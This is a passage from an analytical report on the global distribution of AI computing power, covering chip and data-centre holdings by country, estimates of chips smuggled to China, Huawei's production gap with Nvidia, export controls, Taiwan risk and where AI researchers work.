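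Dozens of countries could more plausibly build frontier models if compute mattered less. That could happen if models reached a performance ceiling on most of the tasks people care about, or if frontier runs stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP while chips kept getting cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a run that costs $225 million in 2026 will cost about $10 million in 2035, which almost any country could afford. But to train a frontier model, these countries would also need the leaders' methods within about three months of the leaders using them, and the leaders would have spent tens of billions of dollars a year to find those methods.

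## Which countries hold the chips and the data centres?

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. But a chip's location doesn't reliably show who can train a frontier model on it, because the chip, its owner and its user may be in three different countries.

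### What customs records can show

Customs offices record goods under an international system of product codes, so analysts can estimate how many AI chips a country has received without seeing inside a data centre. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) use three of these codes to identify AI hardware. Code 8471.50 covers complete servers such as Nvidia's DGX, 8471.80 covers the boards that carry AI chips inside a server, and 8473.30 covers computer parts, including graphics cards. To estimate national shares, analysts must add up each country's imports, subtract what it re-exports, and convert dollars into computing power. Epoch AI also adds chips that countries make for themselves, which matters mainly for China.

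Each of these steps can go wrong. No customs code covers only AI chips, and 8473.30 also includes graphics cards for video games. Many chips cross several borders, first on their own and then inside a server. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a study of American customs data, found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of all US trade in such goods. If an analyst counts a chip's arrival in Mexico but misses its departure, the chip ends up in two countries' totals. Prices also introduce error, because a dollar buys more computing power in a new chip than in an old one.

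Some traders also hide where the goods are going. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling.

A count of individual data centres gives a similar American share. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. That figure also comes from Epoch AI, but from a separate dataset. The cluster data are less useful for China, where the Federal Reserve treats them as a lower bound.

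### Location, ownership and use

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because the hyperscalers have many chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

The companies that use the chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, a little over a quarter of the world total of roughly 22 million. The rest ran recommendation systems, search features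 and other companies' models, among other things.

China's share depends heavily on what one counts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put Chinese companies at around 5% of world compute. Their share is higher when measured by electrical power, at 11.5%, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Neither figure includes smuggled chips, which would raise the 5% to about 8%. That is close to the customs estimate of 10%, though the customs estimate covers a later period. It probably also captures some of the smuggling, since Chinese customs recorded servers that Malaysian customs did not.

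None of these figures includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025).

### Why a host may not be able to use its chips

Malaysia also has the largest AI data centre outside the United States among the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor has 473 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, the fifth most in the world. If its chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, Nusajaya has more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

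That would be plenty for a national project. By the rough formula in the previous section, a near-frontier developer needs 3% to 17% of the leader's compute. That is 50,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents if the leader has as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A frontier developer would need 750,000 to 1.1 million, or about half that if it had few users to serve.

But Malaysia's government can't just start a training run at Nusajaya, because DayOne, a company based in Singapore, rents the site to customers. If the government seized the chips, it would probably lose the operator's engineers, and the US government could block replacements and upgrades. Seizure would also deter future investors. More realistically, Malaysia could bargain before construction, for example by offering land and a grid connection if the operator reserves some capacity for domestic users.

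Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction for the whole industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of connection by itself gives a government control.

Europe has a milder version of Malaysia's problem. It had five percent of world compute at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which was roughly what one frontier developer needed. But those chips were spread across many sites and belonged to many owners, some of them American.

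### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and slightly more than xAI was using at the time.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with chips diverted from legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, nearly 90% of them in two cases. One case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result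 up for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation begins in the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds purchases that bypass vendors. This gives 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two and gave more weight to the first, which has court documents behind it. (The blended median is nevertheless closer to the second figure, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.)

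The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates support its result less than they seem to. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it started from the same 2024 study that Epoch AI used for its grey-market calculation. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is probably Epoch AI's own, since Epoch AI's median is 466,000 when counted in chips.

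Even if 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, the top of the range, it would have had about 13% of world compute at the end of 2025, still far less than the United States.

### The next countries

Europe as a whole comes third. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that in June 2026, all the major AI data centres known in Europe seemed to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Both accounts can be right, because Europe 2031 also counts much smaller sites and some that were still under construction in June.

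Malaysia probably ranks third among individual countries, after the United States and China, because of Nusajaya and a second DayOne site. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation in June 2026.

The ranking by plans looks very different.

| Country | Planned AI capacity | Share of the country's electricity output |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7.7 GW | 9% |
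| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 18% |
| India | 5 GW | 2% |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 4% |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 5% |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 2% |
| Norway | 1.9 GW | 7% |
| Germany | 1.9 GW | 2% |

The capacities come from Europe 2031. Those for France, Norway and Germany are totals expected by 2031, including existing sites, while the others are sums of gigawatt-scale announcements only, so the European countries look somewhat better than they should. The last column roughly compares the sites' electricity needs with recent national output, assuming that they draw 70% of their capacity on average. Japan is missing because its known plans are for sites of a few hundred megawatts.

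Companies may never build some of these sites, and others will be less impressive by the time they open. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle held the record in late 2026 with just over 1 GW. If that pace continued, the record would pass 5 GW, the UAE's entire planned capacity, in late 2028. *Europe 2031* assumes that most of the European plans go ahead but still expects Europe to have only about 5% of world compute, measured by power, in 2031. It expects the United States to have slightly under 70%, China 15% and everyone else 11%.

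Some published rankings of countries' computing power probably count data centres that were only planned. One on the chart-sharing site Voronoi puts the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents on 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as powerful as 120 H100s. The UAE figure also exceeds the world total, which was just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The ranking gives South Korea 5.1 million on about 20,000 chips, and China only 400,000, about a third of what Chinese companies had acquired legally by the end of 2025. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* has nearly the same chip count for China and probably has the same problem.

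### Who controls the supply of chips?

American companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design nearly all the AI chips sold outside China, but they depend on a few foreign suppliers to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors and joins them to their memory in a step called advanced packaging, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with a smaller share from the American company Micron. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

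Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore each delay the world's AI build-out, although none of them has a frontier model. They have more leverage when chips are scarce. In 2026 chip production became the main limit on how fast companies could add compute, and new factories take years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

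But threatening to stop supplies is risky. ASML and TSMC use American components and software, so the US government can retaliate, and SK Hynix would lose its best customers in a boycott. Stopping supplies also wouldn't give the country that did it any chips of its own. A government could more plausibly offer secure supplies in exchange for a guaranteed share of finished chips. Europe 2031 includes something like this in its optimistic scenario, in which Europe uses its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips and triples its share of world compute to 15% by 2031. South Korea could try the same with memory, which Nvidia needs for every AI chip it sells to data centres.

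China has some leverage too. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as do about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But a general breakdown in trade would probably hurt China more. Epoch AI modelled a Taiwan crisis and economic decoupling, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

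### Electricity

Cheap electricity gives a country only a limited advantage, because chips account for most of a data centre's cost and their price is about the same everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12% to 20%.

How soon a data centre gets electricity matters more than the price of that electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, which is worse than doubling its electricity price. They rank the United States and the UAE highest for returns to investors, and Germany, where electricity connections take longest, lowest. The order is sensitive to delays. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The UAE would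 fall to fourth if war in the Middle East slowed its projects by a year and a half.

Lokshin thinks the main obstacle for poorer countries is that foreign customers don't trust their data laws, power contracts or political alignment. This matters less for a national AI project, where the government is the customer, though the project would still need the power quickly.

The UAE's plans would take almost a fifth of the electricity it generates, so it would have to build power stations along with the data centres. India's and Brazil's plans would take only about 2% of their electricity, but data centres there may still be unable to get a grid connection where they need one. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has far fewer AI chips, so electricity is unlikely to be its main constraint.

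The United States might have the hardest time finding enough electricity. Slightly under 70% of the world total that Europe 2031 gives for 2031 is about 250 GW. If all of that were on American soil, it would need roughly a third of the electricity the country now generates. If American companies can't get grid connections at home, they will probably put more of their chips abroad, though they would still own them.

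### How fast the shares could change

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all capacity ever sold. A country that had no chips but bought 10% of one year's output would end the year with 6% of the world's stock. If China received no new chips for a year, its share would fall from 10% to 4%. If the United States received 59% of a year's new capacity, its share would drop from 72% to 64%, the level Metaculus forecasters expected for the start of 2028.

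Buying 10% of a year's output is difficult because the hyperscalers have ordered most of it in advance. Chinese buyers also need approval from both the American and Chinese governments. American officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as approved, not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports (cited in Crawford, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, 2026).

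An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing power, so those chips would add about a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025. The effect on China's share of the world's compute would be much smaller. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Countries' shares will change more slowly if growth in chip sales slows. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will be growing by only a quarter a year by 2031, partly because ASML can't build EUV machines quickly enough. One year's sales would then be about a fifth of the stock, and a country that bought 10% of them would add two percentage points to its share instead of six. But AI chips become uneconomical to run after perhaps five or six years, so companies have yet to make nearly all the chips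 that countries will use in 2035.

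## Can China catch up with or overtake the United States?

China could catch up with the United States by 2035 but is unlikely to before 2030. The main obstacle is chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. To close the gap, China would need far more memory, and either its own advanced chipmaking machines or a way to do without them.

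### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in total computing power is far larger.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

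Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error. The comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries, such as Google and China's Cambricon. It also assumes that all chips reach their rated speed, which overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents, down from 0.76 for last year's Ascend 910C. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's processors from TSMC in Taiwan through a shell company. For the 950, it depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line, so Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller to get more working chips.

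### Memory

For now, a lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than anything else. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory to get around the shortage. These chips are suitable for processing a user's prompt but less so for generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights repeatedly.

Another 510,000 chips use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or got from smugglers. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei dependent on smugglers and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

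The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of silicon wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

The percentage stays low because Nvidia is improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so the gap in total computing power is nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

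The 1% forecast may be too low, because it leaves out chips with slower memory. Huawei doesn't plan to make more of these chips, but it could change its plans if HBM stayed scarce. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI describes an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

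### Manufacturing, packaging and software

More memory won't fix the weakness of the chips themselves. SMIC's best process in mass production is in the 7-nanometre (nm) class, and Epoch AI expects the company to get no further than the 5 nm class this decade. (These names label generations of technology, not measurements.) SMIC would need ASML's EUV machines to go further economically, but it can't buy them. It uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slow and costly. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC fits into the processors of Nvidia's newest chips.

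Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by late 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from making processors larger or putting more of them in each package. Both make each manufacturing fault more expensive. If the plan works, Huawei's 2028 chip will come close to one that Nvidia introduced in late 2024. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, but they still think the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

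Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect more of them. It plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. But chips at opposite ends of Huawei's system have to share connections, so its actual speed will depend on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 suggests that large training runs on Chinese chips are now possible, though not necessarily easy. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips at a new data centre, but only to run its models, according to TechNode (2026).

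### The largest data centres

Satellite images show the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye inferred the computers' power use from an estimate of how much heat the site's cooling equipment could remove, and the type of chip from Huawei's sales.

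Horinger probably isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has grown to about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger now has 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity and the VNET site has about 8%.

These Chinese sites are still big enough to train a large model. If Horinger's chips ran at a quarter of their rated speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. That is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. But American developers have far more capacity left over for experiments and serving users.

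China can put up data centre buildings quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a site whose first 120 megawatts were ready within a year, at a fifth of American costs. The VNET site should reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027. DeepSeek's new data centre could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Both timetables depend on Huawei delivering the chips.

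### What Chinese researchers say

Chinese developers often name computing power as their main constraint. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said their V3.2 model had narrower world knowledge because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. He said serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power. Other Chinese experts were also cautious, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

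People who want to import Nvidia chips say there is a shortage, and their account fits estimates of chip production that are based on other evidence. They do have reasons to emphasise the shortage, because it strengthens the case for imports and gives them an excuse for being behind.

### American export controls in December 2026

The United States has banned sales of HBM and the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, but its policy on finished AI chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

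Few of those chips had arrived by 14 July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler was also pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

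By then Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s. Their American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips each, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, pointed to the effect of national security on its markets. Jensen Huang, who had personally lobbied Trump to allow sales, is no longer chief executive, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026).

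Large sales of H200 chips would quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American officials had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May. If each chip is equivalent to one H100, together they would match the computing power of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

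Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. In May 2026, American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not passed it. By November, Chinese developers were complaining of new American restrictions on renting remote access to chips.

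The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted equipment already in Chinese factories or supplying spare parts for it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that the equipment could then wear out and eventually fail. In August the bill's supporters were trying to add it to the year-end defence bill. China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, rare-earth magnets and other materials that toolmakers need.

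### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

The best evidence that export controls slow China down is that Huawei is short of the products they restrict. It lacks high-bandwidth memory and has no access to EUV machines, and its newest chip has less computing power than the one it built with TSMC's help. American companies spent five times as much on AI data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The controls can't explain all of this spending gap, because Chinese companies also have less money.

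Critics answer that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that reached this conclusion. Rhodium Group's figures are consistent with it. Since mid-2024, sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking tools have grown by 36% a year, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have fallen by 3% a year.

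Huawei has also expanded chip production faster than some observers expected. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips that year and might make fewer. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

But much of that growth relied on foreign parts. The toolmakers' figures may also exaggerate the effect of the controls, since foreign suppliers' sales had been unusually high just before mid-2024. And China was paying to build its own chip industry long before the main controls began in 2022, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the controls have done little to accelerate China's efforts. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it benefits from the controls it wants to tighten, but the dates are correct.

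Both sides can be right about different periods. Controls reduce the number of chips China has now, while the extra demand they create for Chinese tools and memory may take ten years to help China. Lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily end that demand. Beijing has restricted H200 imports even when Washington allowed them, which suggests it would keep supporting Chinese suppliers.

### How China could recover after 2030

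China would find it easiest to catch up if it had its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have advanced lithography until after 2030.

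Mass production could take much longer. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start mass production with the technology until 2019. If China also took 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would start mass production in 2038. Copying a known design should be faster, and the team reportedly includes former ASML engineers, so mass production in the early or mid-2030s seems possible.

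Huawei is also working on a way to do without EUV by stacking two or more layers of 5 nm-class circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. It started with a phone chip in 2026 and reports 54% higher transistor density. The first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. China can still import most of the machines that join the layers.

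AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone processors work, but only 12% of the largest AI processors would work with the same rate of defects. If two layers were stacked, both would work in about half of the phone chips but only about 1% of the AI chips. Nvidia also expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, using a more advanced process.

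The prospects for memory are better. CXMT is only two to three years behind the leaders in ordinary memory chips, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT could expand its HBM production capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. China's other memory makers would add to that.

Electricity is the advantage China already has, and its supply is growing fast, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Rhodium Group estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much energy as American chips for the same work, so American chips could do that much computing with about 110 gigawatts.

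China would struggle to use that much power. At Horinger's efficiency, the million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make in 2028 would need only about 2 gigawatts. Even 18 million would need less than 40 gigawatts. Abundant electricity will help China catch up only once it has many more chips, or if a lack of grid connections stops American companies from using theirs.

By a rough calculation, Huawei would have to double its AI chip output every year from 2030 to match Nvidia's in 2035. This assumes that Huawei makes 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and that Nvidia's output grows by a quarter each year after 2028, reaching about 480 million in 2035. To reach half of Nvidia's output, roughly what a frontier developer needs relative to the leader, Huawei would have to grow by about 75% a year. That is very fast, but Nvidia has grown faster during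 the AI boom.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so the estimate covers whole economies. China's exposure is probably high in large part because its electronics factories use many imported chips.

American frontier AI may be more vulnerable than China's to a conflict over Taiwan. Virtually all the leading AI chips come from Taiwan, as Lawfare points out, while SMIC makes Huawei's chips in mainland China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Export controls may have made a conflict more likely, because China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwanese production if it can't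 buy the best Taiwanese chips.

China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that fighting would probably destroy much of the industry, and that China would have trouble getting TSMC's engineers to cooperate. China's own factories would suffer less, though a blockade could cut them off from foreign tools and parts. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools.

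If Taiwan's chip production stopped at the end of 2028, the United States would keep its lead for some years because it would already have so many chips. Nvidia would have made nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 alone, most of them probably for American companies. Even at 12 to 18 million a year, Huawei would need roughly six to eight years to make as many. But American companies would have trouble replacing chips as they wore out, so China could catch up around 2035. TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel could make up some of the lost production, and the sooner they expand, the less a stoppage in Taiwan would help China.

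### Scenarios for 2035

Rhodium Group has written two contrasting scenarios for 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its allies agree on common security rules for AI systems and networks that keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive uses. They pool electricity and computing power, and buy enough from one another to support industries outside China. They use export controls to preserve a lead in total computing power, and no longer try to freeze Chinese chipmaking at its present level.

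In "Game Over", Washington pressures its allies until they stop cooperating. The allies build small, expensive national systems with Chinese parts, while China uses its control of critical materials to get export controls loosened. Permit disputes stall American power projects. By 2035 China has its own EUV-class machines and supplies AI services, networks and devices to much of the world.

Rhodium Group describes these scenarios as choices rather than predictions and gives no probabilities. The scenarios also cover the whole technology industry, so neither shows which country would have the best model. China could win most of the world's customers with cheap models that are six months old. To also lead at the frontier, Chinese developers would need either about as much computing power as American developers or methods that the Americans couldn't quickly copy.

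If Washington allowed unlimited sales of the best American chips, Chinese companies could catch up in computing power without waiting for SMIC or CXMT, provided they had the money and Beijing let them buy. In one scenario in Anthropic's paper, export controls are looser and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. In the other, the United States closes the gaps in its controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models, and the American lead grows to 12 to 24 months.

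The longer lead is plausible, though Anthropic wants tighter controls and so could be expected to forecast it. The company cites an estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much computing power as China if controls were tighter. The earlier formula for converting a compute gap into a lag gives 8 to 16 months for that ratio, but Chinese developers have so far lagged by less than the formula predicts. If they had to rely entirely on chips with Chinese HBM, the ratio could approach 100, which corresponds to a lag of 16 to 30 months. China would then no longer be near the frontier, but it would probably still have the best models outside the United States.

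## Where are the researchers and the money?

The United States has by far the most money for AI. It probably has the most researchers too, though China now trains and keeps more of its own. Several other countries have enough AI researchers to staff a frontier developer, but few of those researchers have trained a frontier model. The leading companies also pay for much of their research with revenue that a newcomer wouldn't have.

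### Where AI researchers work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the broadest recent count. It uses data from the company Zeki, which looks for people outside China who have published AI research, shared datasets or released models.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net arrivals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 |
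| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 |

The last column is the number of people who moved to a country minus the number who left, calculated from the Index's monthly averages. South Korea's total looks too low for a country that grants more AI patents per person than any other, so Zeki may be missing many researchers there.

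The Index's best-known finding about talent is that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Fortune seems to describe an 80% drop in the last year alone, while The Next Web (2026) reports that 80% of the whole decline came in that year. If 100 scholars moved in 2017 and 11 in 2025, then 55 would have moved in 2024 on Fortune's account and 82 on The Next Web's. On either account, about half or more of the fall came in the last year.

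The 89% drop may not describe arrivals alone, because the Index measures mobility as arrivals minus departures. That difference can fall sharply even when arrivals change only a little. For example, if 1,000 people arrive in a year and 760 leave, the net gain is 240. If arrivals then drop to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net gain is 26, which is 89% lower.

The American net gain peaked at about 3,900 a year in 2022. That was less than 2% of the researchers now in the country, so the fall will take many years to reduce the American total noticeably. The 2025 figure may be too low if Zeki records a move only when the researcher next publishes. The data also leave out China, so we can learn little from them about moves between China and the United States, which are each other's main source of foreign AI scientists.

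In NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, which does include China, University of Virginia researchers found that the United States is training a smaller share of top AI researchers and keeping fewer of them afterwards, while China is training and keeping more. No other leading country in the study increased its training at home, which suggests that most of what the United States lost went to China.

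### Who counts as a top researcher?

Rankings of researchers depend heavily on the measure. Total citations favour people with a few famous papers, and publication counts favour people who write a lot. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, so it favours people with many well-cited papers. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a Georgetown University study with data up to September 2022, found that the most-cited researchers were more likely to work for companies than the leaders on the other two measures. Most of the leading researchers it studied were late in their careers or retired.

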